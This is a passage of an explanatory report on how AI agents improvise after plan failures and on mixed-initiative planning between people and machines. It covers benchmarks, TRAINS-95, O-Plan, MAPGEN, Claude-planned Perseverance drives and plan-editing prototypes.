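Improvising after a failure means dealing with something unexpected, and the largest research effort on this began before language-model agents existed. DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a program called SAIL-ON because AI systems that excelled at chess and Go adapted badly to changing conditions. According to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), the program started in November 2019 and was to run until 2023. In the same article, a researcher on one of the teams said there was "no science of novelty".

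According to *NovPhy* (2023), the program defined a novelty as a situation that violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world, whether or not anyone had stated the assumption. This comes close to the unforeseen problem that improvisation requires. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) reports that some teams built agents and others built generators that changed the agents' environments. The changes could affect objects, other agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals or events. Separating the two jobs was a good idea, because a team that knows what will change can prepare for it.

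One of the environments was the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports on an agent that played series of 100 games against three standard opponents. At some point in each series, an independent evaluator changed the game for the rest of the series. Without any change, the agent won 76 percent of its games. The evaluator used three types of change at three levels of difficulty. Across these nine groups, the agent's detection rate ranged from 32 to 90 percent and its win rate from 29 to 94 percent. The lowest win rate was barely above the 25 percent expected by chance in a four-player game, and the best rival system won 43 percent under the same changes.

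Yet in another of the hard groups, the agent detected the change in only 32 percent of cases but won 82 percent of its games, more than in ordinary Monopoly, so the change evidently did it no harm, or even helped. A high win rate therefore doesn't show that an agent noticed a change or worked out a new way to play, since it may have carried on as before.

More recent tests of language models use simpler failures. In one part of the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a tool stops working and another is designated as its substitute. Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen model switched to the substitute in more than 77 percent of cases, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in fewer than 45 percent. GPT-4o tended to use some other tool for a different action, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to retry the broken one. The scoring treats only the designated substitute as the best response. The test may therefore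 count improvisation as a mistake, because an agent that found an unexpected way around the fault would have been grouped with one that did something irrelevant.

There is even less evidence from physical robots. Xiao and colleagues' household robot tested its guesses and replaced the false ones, which is closer to improvising than any written answer, but they ran only fifteen trials on the real robot. The tool-building robots date from 2019 and 2020.

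### Newer models and mathematical proofs

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The newest GPT model they tested was GPT-5.4, and the newest Gemini model was Gemini 3 Pro. Models have improved quickly since then, so scores of 20 or 25 percent from the middle of the year don't establish the limit of what AI can do.

AI models have meanwhile invented proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody had written these proofs down before, which is strong evidence that the models can do more than repeat solutions from their training text. The low scores of language models on household puzzles are therefore probably not due to a general inability to produce anything new.

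But proving a theorem differs from improvising in the middle of a task. A mathematical problem is stated completely, and its solution follows from known axioms and definitions. A failed attempt leaves the problem unchanged, so a model can make thousands of them, and a person or a proof-checking program can check the result. The courier agent has none of these advantages. It must first notice that the booking has failed, and the fact it needs may be in a calendar it has no obvious reason to open. It cannot take back a document that goes to the wrong person, and it will not know until after five o'clock whether its idea worked.

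The proofs show that current models can invent when the goal is clear and trying again is easy. They don't show that an agent will notice when it needs to invent, or judge correctly whether an untested idea is good enough to act on. The puzzle studies suggest that these may be the harder parts. Models in those studies stopped looking too early, proposed uses that the objects could not support, and offered solutions to problems that had none. These habits could persist even in a model that is very good at mathematics, or newer training may already have removed them, but nobody seems to have checked.

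### The state of the research

In their 2022 survey, Gizzi and colleagues found that research on computer creativity was mostly about producing things like paintings and poems, and that creativity in solving problems had received "very limited focus". They thought the skills behind the Apollo 13 filter were still beyond AI.

In 2022 researchers had no large set of problems for comparing systems, and now they have several, some with thousands of tasks. But the field is small. CreativityBench still described creative problem-solving as underexplored in 2026. EscapeBench, CreativityBench and the picture version all have the same first author, and the last two share a database, so a mistake in it would affect both. Independent groups have yet to confirm most of the findings.

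The tests themselves have weaknesses that more tasks would not fix.

A common problem is that language models do much of the judging. Tian and colleagues used human raters because standard measures of similarity to a reference answer had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.12 with human ratings. Human rating was accurate but slow and costly. CreativityBench avoids part of the problem, since a program can check whether a model named the stored object and part. But GPT-5.2 wrote the objects' descriptions, the uses and the situations, so the benchmark includes any odd assumptions the model makes about how people use objects. A language model also decided which answer was best. The researchers refined the instructions by hand and then checked samples of about 0.1 percent of the output, of which people approved 95 to 98 percent. A sample of that size would include about 14 tasks.

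The solutions may also not be new to the model. The household puzzles and their answers have been public since 2023, and EscapeBench took its puzzles from existing online games. Later models may have read both. The problem is more basic with CreativityBench, because GPT-5.2 wrote every stored solution itself when asked what a part could be used for. When GPT-5.2 takes the test, it therefore already knows every stored solution, yet it gave the stored answer in only 18 percent of the tasks. Part of the reason is surely that other answers were also good. But the low rate also suggests that knowing what a comb can do is different from thinking of the comb when a sink is blocked, and improvisation depends on the second.

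Human or machine judges of a written plan can also miss problems that would appear only when someone carried it out. Ironing a pizza through foil, for example, might tear the foil or make the cheese stick, and the judges have to imagine this. EscapeBench gives the model feedback, but only from a game whose designers decided in advance what works. A player who tried oil instead of soap on the zipper would fail unless the designers had thought of it too. Real environments don't have this limitation, but testing in them is expensive, so the robot studies are small.

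Finally, hardly any test both makes a plan fail and requires the system to invent an alternative. ToolMaze and the *Agent Planning Benchmark* break a tool but supply the alternatives. The puzzles require an unusual solution, but the solver knows there is a puzzle to solve and has no half-finished plan to protect. One can't simply combine the results, for instance by multiplying the rate at which agents notice a fault by the rate at which models solve puzzles, because an agent that has already sent four messages about a courier may think about alternatives quite differently from a model that has just been given a list of objects.

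The closest to a combined test is Goel and colleagues' Minecraft-like game. In it, a familiar action suddenly stopped working, but the agent found a replacement only after long practice. For language-model agents that do office work or write software, there seems to be no published test that breaks a plan, leaves an unlisted solution within reach, and measures how often the agent finds it.

Such a test would not be very hard to build. In the courier example, the testers could first ask a separate copy of the agent to list every way of getting a document across town, so that the tested copy doesn't get ideas from the question. Then they would make every method on that list fail after the agent had started, and leave the colleague's trip in the calendar. A program would check only whether the document arrived, so a solution the testers had not thought of would also count. In half of the runs,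 there would be no colleague and no other way to deliver the document, and the right response would be to tell the user in time. Without those runs, an agent that tries anything at all would look like a good improviser.

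## What mixed-initiative planning is

The agent works alone in a test like that, but in an office it has a user who may know about the colleague's trip or know that the document is confidential. Mixed-initiative planning lets the agent and the user both contribute what they know to a single plan as they make it.

### What counts as initiative

Initiative is the power to start, change or settle part of the planning without being told to. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* describes a phone call in which only one side has initiative. A pizza service's computer asks for the size, then the topping, then the crust, and the caller only answers. If the caller could start by naming all three, or interrupt to ask about the toppings, both sides would have some initiative.

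Planning researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. Burstein and McDermott, in *Issues in the Development of Human-Computer Mixed-Initiative Planning* (1996), described the aim as combining the complementary strengths of people and machines to build good plans faster and more reliably, but this leaves open what each party may do. Ferguson, Allen and Miller, in *TRAINS-95* (1996), came closer to a definition. They wrote that the person and the machine in a mixed-initiative system take part in the dialogue on "roughly equal ground", meaning that each can contribute what it does best, not that the two are equals.

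Jiang and Arkin (2015) define mixed initiative more strictly in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*. They call an initiative mixed only if each member of the team has the authority to seize it from the other. Many systems that their designers call mixed-initiative don't meet this standard, because the person can take over from the robot but not the other way around. Jiang and Arkin also divide a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and count how many of the three are mixed.

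Their standard makes sense for a robot's controls, where one party has to give up control before the other can steer, but it is too strict for a plan that nobody has carried out yet. If the machine changes a draft, the person can change it back, so both can take the initiative even though the person makes the final decision. Recent work on language models uses the term in this weaker sense. In *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026), for example, the AI proposes how to organize the information it is using, and the user can accept, modify or override each proposal.

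### TRAINS-95

TRAINS-95 was a program that helped a person, called the manager, route trains between North American cities. The manager could speak, type or click on a map. In one recorded session, the manager wanted to get trains to Detroit, Syracuse and Montreal, and started with the Chicago to Detroit train. The program drew a route through Toledo and added, without being asked, that bad weather there would delay trains by five hours. The manager accepted the delay. For the train from Atlanta to Syracuse, the program asked the manager for a route. The manager suggested going via Charleston and Pittsburgh. The program warned of construction work at Cincinnati on the way, and the manager chose Buffalo instead of Pittsburgh.

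The program and the manager repeated four steps:

1. Choose the part of the goal to work on.
2. Collect constraints on the solution, such as a city to pass through.
3. Produce a concrete plan as soon as there is enough information for one.
4. Criticize the plan, then correct or accept it.

Many planning programs of the time delayed decisions as long as possible. Ferguson and colleagues designed theirs to commit early because people find it easier to criticize a definite proposal, just as a committee often starts from a rough draft. The program also flagged possible problems with its own proposals. It had no way to determine whether five hours mattered to the manager, so it reported them.

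Producing plans is a small part of such a conversation. Ferguson and colleagues informally analyzed an hour of talk between people solving problems together and found that 23 percent of it was spent suggesting courses of action and 25 percent comparing or evaluating options. The rest included establishing the facts, checking that the other person had understood, and discussing how to approach the problem.

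After a two-minute training video, users completed the task in 73 of 80 sessions, even though the speech recognition was only about 75 percent accurate. A perfect route planner would have been easy to build for such a simple map, but the designers deliberately limited theirs to stretches of fewer than four hops and had it pick paths at random, so users had to help. The experiment is good evidence that people with little training can plan with a machine by talking to it, but it provides no evidence that the two together planned better than a good program would have alone.

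### The shared plan and the agenda

In a longer task, both parties also need a record of what they have settled and what is still open. O-Plan, a planner built at the University of Edinburgh, kept both in one place. Tate's *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan* describes an unfinished plan as a set of constraints on the finished plans that are still possible. The user and the system both add constraints and sometimes relax them.

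If *C* is the set of constraints so far and *P*(*C*) is the set of complete plans that satisfy all of them, then adding a constraint *c* can only narrow the choice:

*P*(*C* ∪ {*c*}) ⊆ *P*(*C*).

Relaxing a constraint widens *P*(*C*) or leaves it unchanged. If *P*(*C*) is empty, the plan is a dead end and somebody has to relax a constraint. Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues (2017) point out in *Help me make a dinner!* that a planner can't always detect a dead end in reasonable time, so it may present one to the user, who then trusts the planner less.

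O-Plan's agenda lists open issues, such as which vehicle to use. The user can delegate work to the system by adding an item, and the system can ask the user for help in the same way. Turn-taking depends on the order of the agenda, since whoever handles the next item has the initiative. The system normally orders items by fixed priorities, but a person can override them. O-Plan treats ordering the agenda and working on the plan as separate roles, although the same person may do both.

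Every change to the plan, whoever makes it, goes through an operator that keeps the plan consistent and can record who was responsible. The architecture puts neither party in charge, so an organization can add its own rules about authority. Tate separates authority to plan from permission to execute. For example, a commander might let the system plan one phase in full detail without letting it carry out any of it. Much of this was still at the design stage. Tate's immediate aim was to let users view the plan and choose or restrict the values of open variables.

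Even with a shared plan, the system must interpret what the user wants. *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning* describes Allen and Ferguson's system for planning the evacuation of a fictional island. When a user tells it to send a truck to the town of Abyss instead of Bath, the user may be changing the goal or only the means. If Bath is part of the goal, the system changes the goal and plans again. Otherwise it replaces only the truck's trips. Similarly, if the user cancels a truck to Abyss, rescuing the people there remains a goal, but if the user tells the system to forget about them, the system removes that goal.

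Allen and Ferguson also wanted the system to accept plans that it could not have produced itself. This can help with a MacGyver problem, because the person can supply the missing idea. A classical planner can check that idea only after somebody adds the new action to its domain model. But a language-model agent can use ordinary knowledge to work out what the action would involve, though it may be wrong.

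### The courier example as a shared plan

Suppose the booking fails at two o'clock, and the user and the agent then work out what to do next. The table tracks the constraints and the agenda.

| What happens | New constraint | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports the failure and proposes courier B, who would leave the document at the front desk. | None | Who carries it? |
| The user rejects this, because a named person has to receive the document. | Hand it to that person | Who carries it? |
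| The agent finds in the calendar that a colleague is going to that office and leaves at three. It asks whether the document is confidential. | None | May the colleague carry it? |
| The user answers that a sealed envelope will do, and plans to ask the colleague after a meeting that ends at three. | Seal the envelope | Will the colleague agree? |
| The agent points out that this is too late and offers to send a message now. The user agrees. | Ask before three | Will the colleague agree? |

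The user thought of the named recipient only after seeing a plan that ignored it. The user corrected the agent's first proposal, and the agent then corrected the timing of a step the user had planned. If the user had only been able to approve or refuse a finished plan, they could have rejected courier B, but the agent would have had no opportunity to correct them.

The user also gave separate permission for the message. The agent was allowed to suggest any step, including one for the user, but it needed permission to send the message.

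### Six questions about control

"Who is in control?" is too vague a question for such an arrangement. It helps to ask separately who sets the goals, who proposes steps, who may change the other's steps, who approves them, who carries them out, and who may interrupt. The typical answers differ as follows:

| | Approval of a finished plan | Supervisory control | Traded control | Mixed-initiative planning |
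|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets goals | Person | Person | Person | Usually the person |
| Proposes steps | Machine | Machine, within its assigned task | Whoever has control | Both |
| Changes the other's steps | Neither | Person | Whoever has control | Both |
| Approves | Person | Person assigns the task, not each step | Varies | Usually the person |
| Executes | Machine | Machine | Each in turn | Either or both |
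| Interrupts | Varies | Person | Person, and the machine may ask for help | Both, during planning |

Many real systems fall between the columns. Anthropic's planning mode, for example, lets the user edit the agent's plan as well as approve it. This is mixed-initiative planning if the agent can also object to an edit and suggest a different one. Otherwise, only the user has initiative after the first draft.

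Under supervisory control, a person assigns tasks to a machine and watches it work. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, add that the person can stop or correct the machine at any time. Their paper is about traded control, in which a robot does most of a task alone and a person takes over completely for a difficult part. Handing control back is dangerous because the robot doesn't know what changed while the person was in control.

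In one example, set on a simulated space station, a user takes over a robot's gripper to pick up a light, but moves the right arm instead of the left and grasps a fire extinguisher. The robot's monitors keep running while the person is in control. They have not detected the left arm closing, so the robot does not go on to the next step. The user notices the mistake, picks up the light with the left arm and later hands back control. By then the robot has also scanned its other arm and recorded the extinguisher, so it can put the extinguisher away. A handover requires this kind of execution monitoring, applied to the person's actions, even when the person and the robot never discuss a plan.

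Adjustable autonomy has no column because it concerns whether the answers can change during the work. An agent might book couriers freely in the morning and need approval for each booking after the first one fails. Either the person or the machine may start such a change in some systems, but only the person could in Kortenkamp and colleagues' system. A mixed-initiative planner can have fixed rules about who approves what, and a system with adjustable autonomy may never discuss a plan with anyone.

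### Scales of automation

An older way to describe control is to put it on one scale. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale with ten levels in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed a shorter version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the machine does |
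|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
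| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

At level 3, the courier agent would show the user a few couriers. At level 5, it would book one after the user approved, and at level 7, it would book one and then tell the user.

Parasuraman and colleagues saw that one number was too coarse for a whole system, so they divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level of automation. The courier agent might read the calendar and estimate travel times without asking anyone, but only suggest a courier.

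Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Coactive Design*, object to the whole approach. They distinguish two things that people call autonomy. Self-sufficiency is being able to do a task without help, and self-directedness is being free to do it without outside control. The ten levels measure only self-directedness, so an agent at level 7 may be excellent or hopeless at finding couriers.

Johnson and colleagues also argue that a scale hides how the parties depend on each other. A pianist may play the same music alone or in a duet, but in a duet has to listen and adjust to the other player. Similarly, a user who needs to know how a task is going depends on the agent's ability to report it, and a user who could help with a choice can do so only if the agent's planner accepts outside guidance. Johnson and colleagues want designers to work out these dependencies before deciding what the machine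 should do by itself. They also think mixed-initiative research has concentrated too much on who gets which task, though they credit it with treating control as something the parties negotiate as they go.

The courier example supports them. The agent corrected the user's timing, but the scale has no level at which the person proposes something and the machine finds a fault in it. At every level the machine offers or decides, and the levels differ in how much the person can do about it, so the scale cannot represent half of a mixed-initiative conversation.

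There is still a case for keeping the scale, because someone who hands a task to an agent needs a short way to state what it may do unasked. Levels 5 and 6 may look alike while the user is answering messages, but if the user is in a meeting, an agent at level 5 does nothing and an agent at level 6 books the courier. Kortenkamp and colleagues used a scale in practice, letting users choose among three settings: full autonomy, manual control, and a middle setting in which the robot asked before each basic action who should perform it. A full analysis of dependencies would be too long to present as a setting. The scale works best for stating authority over one kind of action at a time, and the analysis by Johnson and colleagues is a better guide to what the machine must be able to report, explain and accept.

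### The argument for sharing the initiative

The case for mixed-initiative planning has several parts that its supporters often run together:

1. The person and the machine know different things and are good at different things.
2. A plan that draws on both will therefore be better than a plan that either makes alone.
3. People cannot fully state their goals before planning begins, so the machine needs their reactions along the way.
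4. A person is responsible for what the plan does, and so has to take part in making it.
5. Both should therefore be able to take the initiative during planning.

Ferguson and colleagues supported the first premise with a division of labour in which people knew the high-level goals and how to achieve them, while computers kept track of the details. This was reasonable in 1996, but skills no longer divide so neatly. Language models can interpret a loosely worded request, and the best of them plan as well as classical planners when they have a complete description of the problem. But each party still knows things that the other can't look up, as the failed courier booking showed, so the premise now applies mainly to information rather than skill.

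The second premise doesn't follow from the first, and the evidence on it is mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

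A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the machine is right with probability *A* and the person with probability *H*, and that the person overrules the machine in a share *q* of cases. If the overruled cases are no different from the others, the team is right with probability

*T* = (1 − *q*)*A* + *qH*.

*T* always lies between *H* and *A*, so the team can't beat its better member. With the hotel-review figures, people who relied on their own judgment in 22 percent of cases would bring the team to 69 percent. The experiment doesn't establish that people did this, but the calculation shows that a team gains only if the person overrules the machine mostly when it is wrong, which requires some sign of when that is.

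Most of the experiments were about single decisions in which the AI gave advice. The combination did better in the few that involved creating something, such as a text, and making a plan is partly a task of that kind. In experiments from the 1990s on predicting and avoiding failures in a transport network, people and a program together did better than either alone. These results don't establish whether shared planning usually makes plans better or worse, but a user who keeps replacing the agent's good steps with worse ones may well do harm.

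The third premise has better support. Behnke and colleagues use the example of someone planning a three-course dinner with a machine. Interviewing the cook about every preference first would take a long time with no visible progress, and the answers might contradict each other. Some preferences also arise only during planning. The cook may not have thought about sauces until the machine proposes a cream sauce.

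A machine can get the information it needs by showing the user several finished plans to pick from, if one of them happens to suit the user. In the courier example, three plans with three different couriers would all have left the document at a front desk, and the user's choice would not have told the agent about the named recipient. The user needed a way to add a constraint that the agent hadn't asked about.

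That information can still be hard to interpret when the cook and the machine share the initiative. If the cook asks for a plan without the cream sauce, the request doesn't specify whether to leave it out tonight or always. The cook may also spend time choosing between two other sauces, only for the final plan to replace that course with a soup. Behnke and colleagues expect this to irritate people, because the machine could have found the same plan without the cook's choice.

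Tate holds that fully automated planning is unacceptable in many situations where human responsibility is paramount. According to *A Hybrid Architecture for Real-Time Mixed-Initiative Planning and Control*, the difficulty is that society insists that people plan and control certain critical operations that are at the limit of what people can do. Its examples are two cases in which the people responsible for American warships in the Persian Gulf made bad decisions. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark failed to defend the ship against an Iraqi missile attack that killed 37 of them, and in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

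A person can be responsible for a plan without helping to write it. A manager can be responsible for a budget somebody else wrote, if the manager understood it and could have refused it. Someone who contributed one step to a long plan, on the other hand, may have little idea what the rest will do. Responsibility is therefore a reason to give people plans they can understand, enough time to refuse them, and a record of who changed what, like the one O-Plan's operators could keep. It is a much weaker reason to let the machine change the person's steps. Those changes have to be justified by information that the machine has and the person lacks.

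## How planning work has been divided in working systems

People responsible for a plan have to understand it well enough to reject it. The staff who planned each day for NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity had to defend their plan at a meeting before it was sent to the rovers, which limited how much of it they let their software, MAPGEN, make alone.

Three newer systems divide the work differently. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude planned two drives for another Mars rover, Perseverance. In Magentic-UI, a prototype from Microsoft, a user and several language-model agents share a plan written as a list. AMBIPOM, a prototype from Megagon Labs, displays the plan as a graph.

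| | Proposes steps | Changes them | Approves | Executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPGEN | Scientists and engineers request activities, and a human operator and the program schedule them | Operator and program | A meeting of scientists and mission specialists | Rover |
| Perseverance drives | Claude | Claude, then the rover's drivers | Engineers | Rover |
| Magentic-UI | Lead agent | User and lead agent | User | Agents, and the user for some steps |
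| AMBIPOM | Language model | User, and the model on request | User, by starting the run | Agents |

### Planning a day on Mars with MAPGEN

Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004. NASA designed the mission so that each rover could receive a new plan every Martian day, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. According to Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, the team wanted to wait for the latest data and still had to finish in time for the next transmission. This left 19.5 hours for the following steps:

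1. The team analyses the previous day's data to find out what state the rover and its surroundings are in.
2. The scientists choose observations for the next day. They deliberately request more than the rover can do, so that none of its capacity goes to waste.
3. An operator, whose title is tactical activity planner, combines these requests with the engineers' and uses MAPGEN to build a detailed schedule.
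4. The operator presents the plan at the approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticize it and may change it slightly.
5. The team turns the approved plan into low-level commands, checks them and sends them to the rover.

The schedule had to satisfy constraints from several sources. One flight rule, for example, forbade moving the rover's arm during a drive. Scientists added requirements for the day, such as at least 30 minutes between two measurements of the atmosphere. The program added other constraints when it had to make an arbitrary choice, such as whether to put driving or arm work first, since the two could not overlap.

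Older planning software for spacecraft mostly simulated a plan and reported which rules it broke. MAPGEN enforced the timing constraints in the background while the operator worked. A typical constraint on the starting times of two activities A and B has the form

*l* ≤ *t*_B − *t*_A ≤ *u*,

where *l* and *u* are the shortest and longest permitted gaps. From all such constraints together, the program can quickly compute the earliest and latest time at which each activity could start. Every time in that range belongs to at least one complete schedule that satisfies all the timing constraints, so moving one activity within its range can always lead to another valid schedule.

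Suppose that image B must start between 30 minutes and six hours after image A, and that both must start between 10:00 and 15:00. A can then start no later than 14:30. If A is scheduled for 10:00 and B for 11:00, and the operator drags A to 11:30, the program moves B to 12:00, the allowed time closest to 11:00. If the operator tries to drag A to 14:45, A stops at 14:30. Bresina and colleagues call this a constrained move.

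A constrained move preserved the program's arbitrary orderings. If the program had scheduled a drive before some arm work, dragging the drive later pushed the arm work later too. An operator who wanted the arm work first could use a "super-move". Bresina and colleagues explain that the program then removed the activity from the plan, waited for the operator to drop it at a chosen time, and searched for a plan that put it as close as possible to that time. If it found none, it left the old plan unchanged.

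The program also kept activities as close to their old times as it could. After every operation, it displayed the valid schedule closest to the operator's previous one. Plan stability, as a count of added and removed actions, would not measure changes in timing. To limit these changes, the program maintained a reference schedule, which it updated as the plan developed. The reference schedule didn't have to satisfy the constraints, so an operator could sketch a rough plan and have the program turn it into a valid one.

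MAPGEN and its operator did not share the initiative equally. MAPGEN could block a move or shift the operator's other activities, but it made plans only on request and did not prompt the operator for help.

### Why operators rarely used "plan everything"

Operators could choose how much of the search to leave to the program:

- "Plan everything" looked for a plan with as much science as possible.
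- "Plan this and everything related to it" added the observations that the operator had selected to the existing plan.
- "Plan this and try to put it here" added a single activity near a time that the operator had chosen.

The first option worked well by its own measure, since its plans included nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used it. Bresina and colleagues give two reasons.

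At the approval meeting, the operator had trouble explaining why one activity came before another, because the automatic plans had no structure that a person could easily follow. Early tests had already indicated that a plan made entirely by the program was too difficult to analyse in the time available.

The other reason was that the program's model left out much of what made a plan good. Scientists had preferences about when observations should happen and which ones to give up first. The team also wanted a sensible pattern of power use over the day and a plan simple enough to turn into commands. A plan could include nearly as many observations as possible and still be poor in all these respects.

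Operators often used the second option instead, adding a few observations at a time. The resulting plan was similar to the fully automatic one, but they understood it because they had followed each addition, and they could adjust it along the way. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which matters when a meeting is approaching. This suggests that building the plan in pieces mainly helped operators explain and adjust it, rather than fit in more science.

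SpaceNews reported that mission staff estimated MAPGEN increased the science from the mission by 20 to 40 percent. MAPGEN's builders relayed the estimate to the public, and it is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar days planned with and without MAPGEN would be.

### The shortcomings its builders reported

The clearest lesson for Bresina and colleagues was that the program needed to give better explanations, especially when it could not fit an activity into the plan. It could list constraints that could not all be satisfied together. Operators found these lists useful when editing constraints, but during planning a list could have hundreds of entries, and only the developers used them, to find bugs.

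The lists were so long partly because operators built the plan in pieces. The program had ordered the earlier activities before it knew about the constraints on a later one, so a conflict could involve a long chain of the program's own arbitrary choices. Building the plan in pieces helped operators understand it, but made it harder for the program to explain why something didn't fit. Bresina and colleagues found that grouping related constraints typically made the lists about ten times shorter, although the groups themselves might be confusing.

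Operators also had very limited ways to state preferences, as opposed to requirements. A scientist could require three images to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing, or say that a reading was allowed between 10:00 and 15:00 but best around noon.

Operators also wanted to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule, as people often do when rearranging a schedule. The builders had designed a way to switch rules off and on but never had the chance to add it. Operators also wanted to protect part of a plan from changes, and to ask the program questions such as what they would have to drop to drive further.

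MAPGEN had another limitation that an operator might not notice. To respond quickly, it stopped trying to schedule an activity once the effort exceeded a limit set by the activity's priority, so a rejected observation might still have fitted into the plan.

### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

For most of the history of Mars rovers, human drivers have planned each route by placing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Claude planned the routes for Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude then examined orbital images, built a path from ten-metre segments, criticized and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

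The engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), they checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. They also reviewed the route themselves and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Where the route ran through a narrow corridor, ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers divided that stretch more precisely. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

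JPL's statement that the team created the route without input from human route planners is an exaggeration, given the change at the ripples. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* also marks short stretches at the start of the second drive that the drivers had determined from the rover's own images.

Here, engineers accepted nearly all of a plan that the machine had generated as a whole, which MAPGEN's operators seldom did. The kind of plan probably explains much of the difference. An experienced driver can check a route for hazards by looking along it on a map, while a day's schedule depends on many constraints that nobody can see at once.

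The two systems also lacked different kinds of information. Claude was missing some images, which the engineers could include next time, while MAPGEN was missing preferences that the scientists had never written down, some of which might have been hard to write down.

The engineers estimate that this method will halve the time it takes to plan a route. Two successful drives show that it can work, but they are too few to establish how often a serious error would get past both the simulation and the drivers.

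### A plan that the user and the agents share

Usually only one person looks at a plan made with language-model agents, and there is no approval meeting. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around that person. When the user makes a request, a lead agent first asks about anything unclear. It then writes a plan as a numbered list in ordinary language and assigns each step to an agent that can browse the web, write code or handle files. The user can rewrite steps directly, or ask the lead agent to change the plan or write a new one. No step runs until the user accepts the plan.

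Mozannar and colleagues chose a plain list because users can read and edit it easily, but it can't include branches, such as "if the first shop is closed, try the second", or steps that run at the same time.

The user can stop the agents at any time, take over the web browser and hand it back. The lead agent can also assign a step to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA. It is instructed to try the other agents first and interrupt the user as little as possible.

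Mozannar and colleagues measured the value of involving a user by having language models simulate one. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code. Magentic-UI ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
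| GPT-4o with a human-written solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The simulated user did more than respond to requests, which may explain why these gains look large for so few of them. It also commented on the plan beforehand and gave the final answer whenever the agents had none. The user with the solution plan gave the final answer in 18 percent of the tasks, and the solution plans often contained the correct answer. These tasks could therefore account for much of the total gain of about 22 percentage points.

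Mozannar and colleagues consider the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real users can step in whenever they like. This assumes that stepping in does no harm.

Twelve real users also tried the system for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They rated the interface 74.6 out of 100 on average on a standard usability scale, though only five said they would like to use it frequently. Many edited the plan before running it, usually to add their own preferences, and three were disappointed that the agents did not adopt their changes.

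Some users saw problems and did not correct them. One noticed that the agent was not looking up prices on the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust the result. Another accepted five recipes although there were six.

### Three ways to vary an edit

If users are to correct a plan, it may matter how they do it. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, classified edits by three properties, which they call axes:

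- Mode: the user either changes the plan directly or describes the change in words and has a language model make it.
- Scope: a request in words applies either to the whole plan or to a part that the user has selected.
- Level: a direct change either adds, deletes or alters a single element, or it does something larger, such as merging several steps or splitting one.

Their prototype, AMBIPOM, draws the plan as a graph. Each box is a task for one agent, and each arrow carries a result from one task to another. If *P* is the current plan and the user asks for a change to all of it, the model writes a new one:

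*P*′ = planner(*P*, request).

If the user selects a part *S*, the model rewrites only that part, and the program joins it to the rest:

*P*′ = planner(*S*, request) ⊕ (*P* \ *S*).

In the courier example, the user could select the booking step and ask for a courier who hands documents over in person. The messages to reception and the receiving office would not change.

To test how well a model makes such changes, the researchers damaged 200 good plans to create 1,150 faulty ones, and wrote a request to correct each fault. On the arithmetic problems, they also ran the corrected plans. When the model rewrote the whole plan, 84 percent of the runs gave the right answer, compared with 54.5 percent when it rewrote only the selected part. The gap was widest when the correction was to merge parallel steps into one (76 percent compared with 2 percent), and almost as wide when it was to add a missing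 step (86 percent compared with 12.8 percent). A new step has to connect to its neighbours, and the model had not been given most of the plan. Giving it the whole plan while it rewrote only the selected part raised the average to 65.7 percent. The wording of the requests may also have contributed to the gap, since requests about the whole plan identified steps by number and the others didn't.

Selecting part of the plan to rewrite kept everything else unchanged. But rewriting the whole plan also changed little, at most 3 percent of the other steps on average for every type of fault. Participants in the user study feared whole-plan rewrites more than these figures justify. One compared them to rolling dice and worried that they could ruin the plan.

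### Whether editing improves the plan

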